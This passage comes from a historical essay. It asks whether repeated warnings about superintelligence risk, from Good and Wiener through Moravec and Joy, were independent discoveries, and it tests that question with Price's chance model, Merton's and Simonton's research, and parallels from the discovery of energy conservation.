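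The two most prominent warnings of 2025 were the scenario *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) says that both rest on an argument from Good's 1965 paper and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an intelligence explosion leads to superintelligence and then to a machine whose goals are fatal to people. Kurzweil belongs to the same line, since he credits Good with first proposing the explosion, according to *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023). El Louadi's account is convincing for self-improvement, but the problem of giving a machine the wrong goal is older than Good's paper.

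Biographies can make their subjects look more original than they were. *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a book chapter about Bostrom, says he was studying "little-known phenomena called 'existential risks'" as early as 2001. The phrase was little known, but in 1970, before Bostrom was born, Good had proposed an association to study the danger from ultraintelligent machines.

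## What research on multiple discovery says about the case

At least four explanations could account for the repeated warnings. Computers may have made the danger obvious to anyone who thought about them. People may have passed the idea to one another. They may have taken it separately from common sources such as Butler or science fiction. Or later readers may have grouped together statements that were not very similar. Any of these explanations has to account for the repetition better than chance does, and chance alone produces a surprising amount of it.

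### How much repetition luck produces

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price used a simple model to show how chance alone can produce multiple discoveries. He imagined a thousand blindfolded people who each reach once into a tree with a thousand apples. The people stand for scientists and the apples for ideas. Everyone is equally clever and every apple is equally easy to reach, but several people still reach for some of the apples and no one reaches for others.

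If researchers find ideas at random, and find each idea *m* times on average, the share they find exactly *k* times is e⁻ᵐ*m*ᵏ/*k*!, the Poisson distribution. With an average of one, they miss about 37 per cent of the ideas, find 37 per cent once, 18 per cent twice and 8 per cent three or more times. About a quarter of all ideas would therefore be multiples, even though they were no more likely to be found than the ideas that everyone missed.

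Price could easily compare the model with 264 multiples that Merton had studied, because the model also happens to give 264 multiples for every thousand ideas.

| Independent discoverers | Price's model, per 1,000 ideas | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown |
| 1 | 368 | Not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

In 1978 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested the model on Merton's list and on Ogburn and Thomas's. According to *Abstracts 1-199*, his digest of his own papers, the model predicted almost all the variation in the number of discoverers. Merton had taken multiples as a sign that discoveries become inevitable. Simonton concluded that people fail to make a large proportion of possible discoveries, so progress is largely indeterminate. He thought the great-genius theory did no better. In 1979 he compared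 chance, genius and the zeitgeist, or spirit of the times, as explanations, using 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance came out best, followed by the zeitgeist.

Under Price's model, a small number of independent warnings is weak evidence of how obvious the danger was. An idea that attracts two discoverers on average will have exactly two 27 per cent of the time. An idea that attracts only one on average, which everybody could easily have missed, will still have exactly two 18 per cent of the time.

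Unlike the pickers in the model, scientists can learn what others have found by reading journals. The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner replied to Simonton in 1983 that communication affects the pattern of multiple discoveries, because people who hear of a discovery stop trying to make it. They preferred a model in which each discovery lowers the chance of another. For example, ten engineers might all be about to have the same idea. One publishes it, eight read the article, and the last has the idea independently. A historian would then find only two discoverers, although all ten engineers had been close to the idea.

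It is hard to choose between the two models because they can give similar numbers of double and triple discoveries. They differ mostly in how many ideas they imply nobody found, which historians cannot count. But by Brannigan and Wanner's reasoning, once *Playboy* had printed Clarke's account of Good's argument in 1968, there would be few independent discoverers even if the argument was obvious.

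### The long tail

Price's model does worst in the last row of the table, where Merton has eleven cases and the model predicts about one. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) found the same excess in four collections: Merton's cases, 1,434 multiples gathered by Simonton, 880 from a database of protein structures, and 624 they identified among journal articles. All four have a long tail, with a few discoveries having far more discoverers than the Poisson distribution predicts. Li and colleagues reject the Poisson model but agree with Merton that discoveries are inevitable under the right conditions.

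Such a tail would appear if more people looked for some ideas than for others. If 900 of Price's apples hang high and attract an average of half a hand each, while the other 100 hang low and attract an average of five and a half, the overall average is still one. But pickers now miss about 546 apples instead of 368, and about 47 apples, instead of about one, attract six or more hands. A long tail is therefore compatible with many ideas being easy to miss, and it doesn't show whether superintelligence risk was one of them.

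Li and colleagues used the disruption index to find multiples among journal articles. The index measures how far a paper replaces the work it builds on, and is calculated as *D* = (*Nᵢ* − *Nⱼ*)/(*Nᵢ* + *Nⱼ* + *Nₖ*). *Nᵢ* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *Nⱼ* is the number that cite both the paper and its references, and *Nₖ* is the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 means later authors mostly stopped citing the older work. If several highly disruptive papers had the same most-cited reference, they counted those papers as a multiple.

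In one example from Li and colleagues, the American logician Alonzo Church reworked Kurt Gödel's theorems about the limits of mathematical proof in 1936, and Turing reworked them by a different method soon afterwards. But papers that build on the same earlier work are not necessarily independent of each other. Li and colleagues acknowledge this in the caption to their main chart, where they write that multiple discoveries "are not independent". The same reasoning, applied to warnings about machines, could count Clarke's 1968 essay and Vinge's 1993 paper as a multiple discovery because both build on Good, even though Clarke and Vinge both named him.

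Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) point out in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* that the index can also hide real multiples. Suppose two papers announce the same breakthrough, every later author cites both, and nobody cites anything older. Each paper scores 1. If one had cited the other, the citing paper would score −1, because every later paper would cite both it and one of its references. Kim and colleagues devised a measure that uses the wider network of citations, and examined the ten landmark papers on which it disagreed most with the old index. All ten belonged to simultaneous breakthroughs, although some of these were by one set of authors who had published in two parts.

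### How long the world might have waited

Lists of famous multiples show that people sometimes make the same discovery independently, but not how often. Matt Clancy, who writes about research on innovation, collected estimates in *How common is independent discovery?* In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of being beaten during a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. In structural biology, where teams deposit their results in a database before publication, 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Clancy thinks 2 to 3 per cent is plausible for academic papers in general. For American patents, he calculates about 0.02 per cent.

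The figure is higher for ideas that people expect to be important. The most popular group of proteins in the database received almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy estimates that if an idea has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of being discovered each year, the chance that nobody will find it within twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent. If the annual chance is 10 per cent, that falls to 12 per cent. He thinks the ideas most likely to be missed are those that seem important only in retrospect, because few people are looking for them.

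Superintelligence risk was probably such an idea for much of the period. In 1970 Good still had to argue that it was not too early to consider the risk. But Clancy's rates come from finished research, which takes months or years. Thinking of a machine that designs a better machine can take only an afternoon, so the rate for such speculations could be much higher.

The same kind of arithmetic applies to the warnings. Suppose independent warnings arrive at random but at a constant average rate, and there were three between 1950 and 2000. The rate is then 0.06 a year, or 1.2 every twenty years, so the chance that a given twenty-year period contains no warning is e⁻¹·², about 30 per cent. If there were fifteen, the average is six every twenty years, and the chance of none is e⁻⁶, about 0.2 per cent.

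Those two numbers are close to the lowest and highest reasonable counts, since four of the fourteen authors in the earlier table had no known contact with a predecessor. A twenty-year silence was therefore either a serious possibility or almost impossible, depending mainly on how strictly one judges independence. Even a correct count of three would leave much uncertainty about the underlying rate. Three warnings in fifty years could easily come from a process that averages one in that time, which would give a 67 per cent chance of a twenty-year gap, or from one that averages eight, which would give a 4 per cent chance.

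The rate was almost certainly not constant either. Far more people worked with computers in 1990 than in 1950, which should have raised it. But a growing share of them had already heard the argument and could no longer discover it independently. These changes may have partly offset each other, though nobody knows by how much.

The history gives one rough estimate of how long the self-improvement claim would have been delayed without Good. Good presented the claim in 1958, and Moravec wrote his first version in 1976. If Moravec didn't know of Good's argument, and nobody else would have made it in between, the delay would have been about eighteen years. The claim would also have come without the warning, because Moravec was not worried about control.

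### Whether computers made the idea obvious

In *English Men of Science* (1874), the Victorian scientist and statistician Francis Galton wrote that few discoveries are due to one person alone. He described "vague and imperfect ideas" that float in conversation and literature and develop until someone quicker than the rest sees them clearly. Five years later, George Eliot's narrator said almost the same about the premises of his argument for machine successors.

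Serious discussion of the idea began when electronic computers appeared, as we would expect if computers had made the idea ripe. Between 1947 and 1949, Turing, Wiener, Dubarle and the monk Trethowan all wrote or spoke about what the new machines might do to human authority. But Butler and Campbell had written before electronic computers existed, so people could have the idea without them. Computers gave scientists a reason to discuss it as something that might happen.

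An informal experiment by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, shows how misleading the word "obvious" can be. Simonton recounts in *Creativity in Science* (2004) that Simon had lunch separately with eight colleagues in applied mathematics and asked each for one smooth formula to fit his data, which he said followed an exponential curve for large values and a straight line for small ones. Five of them produced an answer within a few minutes, not knowing that it was the law of radiation that helped win Max Planck a Nobel Prize.

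The formula was easy to find once Simon had reduced the problem to fitting a curve. Good's argument may be similar. An engineer who was asked what would happen if a machine were better than engineers at designing machines might well arrive quickly at the idea of an intelligence explosion. But someone had to think of the question first, and by Good's account few scientists did.

Thomas Kuhn wrote in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of his 1962 book on scientific revolutions, that discoveries are extended episodes that begin when scientists notice nature violating their expectations. Most of the early warnings about machines did not begin this way. The closest case was Samuel's defeat by his own draughts program. Merton's theory of ripeness requires people to be thinking about the same problem at the same time, and they had less reason to do so without a surprising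 result to explain.

Merton's view of genius suggests another test of ripeness. He thought that other people would eventually repeat a genius's discoveries, but that it would take a considerable number of them. He therefore rejected the choice between indispensable geniuses and an irresistible course of history. Good fits this description of genius fairly well, because he combined all four claims in 1958, whereas it took Cade, Moravec and Solomonoff together to cover them. If these three worked independently, the four claims would have appeared by 1985 without Good, but someone would still have had to combine them.

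### What happens when people cannot communicate

People who exchange ideas may agree because the answer was obvious or because they heard it from each other. Communities that have lost contact provide a better test, and Clancy describes two cases. During the First World War, scientists received journals from enemy countries more than a year late, and the share of their citations going to the other side's work fell by 85 per cent. Judging by paper titles, the two sides' research grew less similar each year until the war ended.

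The Cold War separated Soviet and American mathematicians for much longer. When contact resumed, Persi Diaconis of Harvard asked a Soviet colleague for help with a problem he had been unable to solve for twenty years, even after asking everyone in America who might know the answer. He learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Whole areas of mathematics had therefore developed on only one side. This doesn't show that the most important results would have stayed unknown, and Clancy suspects that those are the most likely to have had independent discoverers.

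These cases make transmission a more plausible explanation for the resemblance between Turing, Good, Clarke and Minsky, who had ample opportunity to hear the same arguments. They also make Lem more interesting, because he wrote in Poland and raised the control claim without Good's self-improvement argument. One would expect this if control was widely discussed and self-improvement was not. But Lem read Western work on cybernetics, so he was not isolated the way Diaconis was. Searching Soviet writing on cybernetics from the 1960s would test ripeness better than listing more authors who wrote in English.

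Transmission still doesn't explain where the idea came from. Clarke could learn about the intelligence explosion from Good, but Good had to get it from another source or work it out himself. Contact with an idea also doesn't ensure that it will spread. Turing's 1951 broadcasts, for example, drew little response.

### The religious pattern

Several authors named Butler and science fiction as sources. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argues that Moravec and Kurzweil took the structure of their forecasts from a much older common source, Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing such as the Book of Revelation and the ancient Jewish text 4 Ezra. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarises his argument.

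Geraci finds four shared elements. The world consists of two opposed parts, which in these forecasts are mind and body, or software and hardware. The present is unsatisfactory, because biological minds learn slowly and then die. A glorious new world will replace it, and Moravec calls his version a "Mind Fire" of computation that spreads across the universe. People will enter this world in a new form by transferring their minds to machines.

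The order of events is a more specific resemblance. In one Christian account, Jesus reigns on earth for a thousand years before the earth is destroyed and a New Jerusalem is created. Geraci sees the same two stages in the belief that technology will first create a paradise on earth and then end biological life. In Moravec's *Robot*, people likewise live in comfort for a period before robots displace them. But Moravec gives economic reasons for both stages, so he could have arrived at the order without the religious model.

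The pattern fits the writers who welcomed the change much better than those who feared it. Believers in an apocalypse expect to be saved, but Wiener promised no salvation, and Joy rejected Kurzweil's offer of near immortality in a machine. Neither treated the body as something to escape. Religion might help explain why Moravec presented human displacement as good news, but it explains little about why Wiener thought a fast machine would be hard to correct.

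A source that was available to everyone is also difficult to test. Most educated people in Britain and America knew something of the Book of Revelation in 1950, including thousands of engineers who made no predictions about superintelligence. Shared religious background therefore cannot explain by itself why these few people made the claim. The background may have influenced how they described the claim and made their readers more receptive. Syed Mustafa Ali, another contributor to the symposium, objects instead that Geraci leaves out the history and politics of race and colonialism.

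Science fiction is easier to test as an explanation, because authors often named the stories. It is strong for the idea of hostile or uncontrollable machines, but weaker for what the stories did not contain, such as Cade's argument about rival governments or Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power.

### How a statement becomes a discovery

*Multiple Discovery* (2026), an overview of the subject, counts independent results as a multiple if they are "similar". Someone other than the discoverers usually decides whether results are similar, since the discoverers may never have heard of one another.

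Brannigan made this the centre of his theory of discovery in *The Social Basis of Scientific Discoveries* (1981). He argued that a discovery is a status that a community gives to a piece of work, often long after its author has finished it. Gregor Mendel, for example, published his experiments on peas in 1866, and his contemporaries read them as a contribution to the study of hybrid plants. In 1900 several botanists who had obtained similar results were disputing who deserved the credit, and they recognised Mendel as their predecessor. This recognition made him the founder of genetics, a science that had not existed when he wrote.

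Something similar happened to Good, whose warnings attracted little notice at first. After Vinge and Yudkowsky took up the idea of an intelligence explosion, readers came to see Good as its discoverer. Geraci and Robinson extend the history back to Vannevar Bush, who in 1945 imagined a desk that would store and link its owner's documents. Including Bush makes sense only to readers who already know that Good and Moravec come later.

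Brannigan's theory explains how the list came about better than it explains the texts. Later recognition changed Good's reputation but added nothing to his 1958 argument. Turing's case fits the theory better, because readers who credit him with discovering the whole danger have to supply the self-improvement argument themselves.

### The parallel with energy

The closest parallel is Kuhn's 1959 study of the discovery of energy conservation, the law that energy can change form but its total amount stays the same. According to Kipnis (2008), Kuhn named twelve simultaneous discoverers between 1830 and 1850 and divided them into three groups. One group included the physician Robert Mayer, the brewer's son James Joule, the engineer Ludwig Colding and the physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz. Another included the French engineer Sadi Carnot.

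Bowler and Morus (2020), in *The Conservation of Energy*, ask whether these people all discovered the same thing. Carnot wanted to make steam engines more efficient. In 1824 he explained that heat, which he believed to be a fluid, does work by passing from a hot body to a cold one, much as water turns a mill wheel by falling. He thought the engine used up none of the heat. Joule started by measuring how much zinc his electric motors consumed. In 1845 he let falling weights turn a paddle in a container of water, and found that warming a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit took as much work as lifting 890 pounds by one foot. He concluded that work and heat turn into each other.

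Carnot's published theory and Joule's contradict each other on whether an engine uses up heat, although Carnot's unpublished notes show that he later changed his mind. Other scientists of the time wrote about the "correlation" or "conversion" of forces, and the word "energy" came into use only late in this period. Bowler and Morus doubt whether anyone can discover a general principle the way an astronomer discovers a planet.

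Wiener and Moravec differ in much the same way as Carnot and Joule. Wiener feared machines that had been given the wrong instructions, whereas Moravec described machines that could replace people even while following the right ones. Each described part of what later writers called the risk from superintelligence, though neither used that phrase.

Kuhn thought the discoverers of energy conservation had three things in common: an interest in engines, new ways of turning one natural force into another, and a philosophy that treated nature as a unity. Turing, Good and Wiener also had experience in common, since all three had worked on wartime problems that involved calculating machines or automatic control. But shared circumstances are easy to find after the event. *Kuhn Revisited*, a 2026 conference paper, calls Kuhn's study "as flawed as it was insightful". It expands Kuhn's twelve pioneers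 to twenty and proposes different causes, some of them individual. Historians still disagree about who discovered energy conservation and why, although physicists can state the law exactly.

In the history of energy, different people supplied the parts before others combined them, whereas Good had combined all four claims about superintelligence by 1958. Most of the other authors in the table wrote later and made fewer of the claims. Several seem not to have known that anyone had already combined them.

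### Comparing the explanations

No single explanation accounts for all four claims.

| Explanation | What it explains best | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ripeness | Scientists' serious interest from the late 1940s | Butler and Campbell had the ideas before electronic computers existed |
| Transmission | The spread of Good's self-improvement argument | Moravec and Solomonoff have no known link to Good |
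| Common sources | The control and displacement claims | The stories lack Wiener's argument about speed and Moravec's about hardware |
| Later grouping | Why Moravec and Wiener are on the same list | Good, Clarke and Vinge really did make the same argument |

The evidence is strongest for transmission and next strongest for common sources, because in both cases it often consists of quotations and acknowledgements. Ripeness is harder to confirm because it predicts independent statements, and fewer people could reach the argument independently as it circulated. Ripeness probably did affect who was willing to listen. Joy, for instance, began to worry only when Kurzweil persuaded him that such machines might come soon.

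Later grouping differs from the other three explanations because it explains why the statements are listed together, not why people made them. It can also be true alongside the others. For example, Vinge borrowed from Good, but a reader may still be wrong to treat Vinge and Turing as having made the same discovery.

### Repeating a warning that nobody heard

Repeating a discovery can be useful even when it adds nothing new. Merton objected to an old argument that all but one of the discoverers in any multiple discovery are superfluous, since the discovery would have been made without them. He called this argument "logically air-tight and sociologically false". A discovery affects science only if other scientists notice it, so someone has to repeat a discovery that went unnoticed.

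This happened with energy. According to the Linda Hall Library, Joule wrote his first paper on the mechanical value of heat a year after Mayer's work on the subject, "completely unaware" of it. When Mayer saw Joule getting the credit, he wrote several more papers, but they had no effect. Joule's work was redundant in that Mayer had found the result first, but physicists who had missed Mayer's work could learn it from Joule.

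Merton borrowed from engineers the idea that some redundancy protects a message against errors. If, for example, each warning about machines has a 10 per cent chance of reaching people who will act on it, the chance that at least one of fifteen warnings succeeds is 79 per cent. Each additional warning adds less than the one before, and the fifteenth adds only about two percentage points. Merton wanted to find the point at which further repetition stops being worth the effort, but he admitted that he had barely formulated the problem.

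For this purpose, the warnings don't have to be independent. Clarke took his argument from Good and probably did more than Good to make it known. Joy made much the same point to people who said his concerns were not new. Authors still had to raise the matter in 2000, which suggests that few had listened.

But people may also repeat a warning because others heard it and disagreed. Wiener and Joy both received published replies within months, so the number of warnings alone cannot show that nobody paid attention. Good's 1970 proposal for an association is better evidence of neglect, because he asked for a specific response and apparently received none.

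Independence also matters when people use repetition as evidence that a warning is correct. Fifteen copies of Good's argument can reach more readers, but they all lack the same step. Independent authors provide better support, though Merton cautioned that they too have sometimes reached the same wrong conclusion. Good and Moravec had no known contact and used different methods, but the dates by which they expected machines to match or surpass people were both decades too early.
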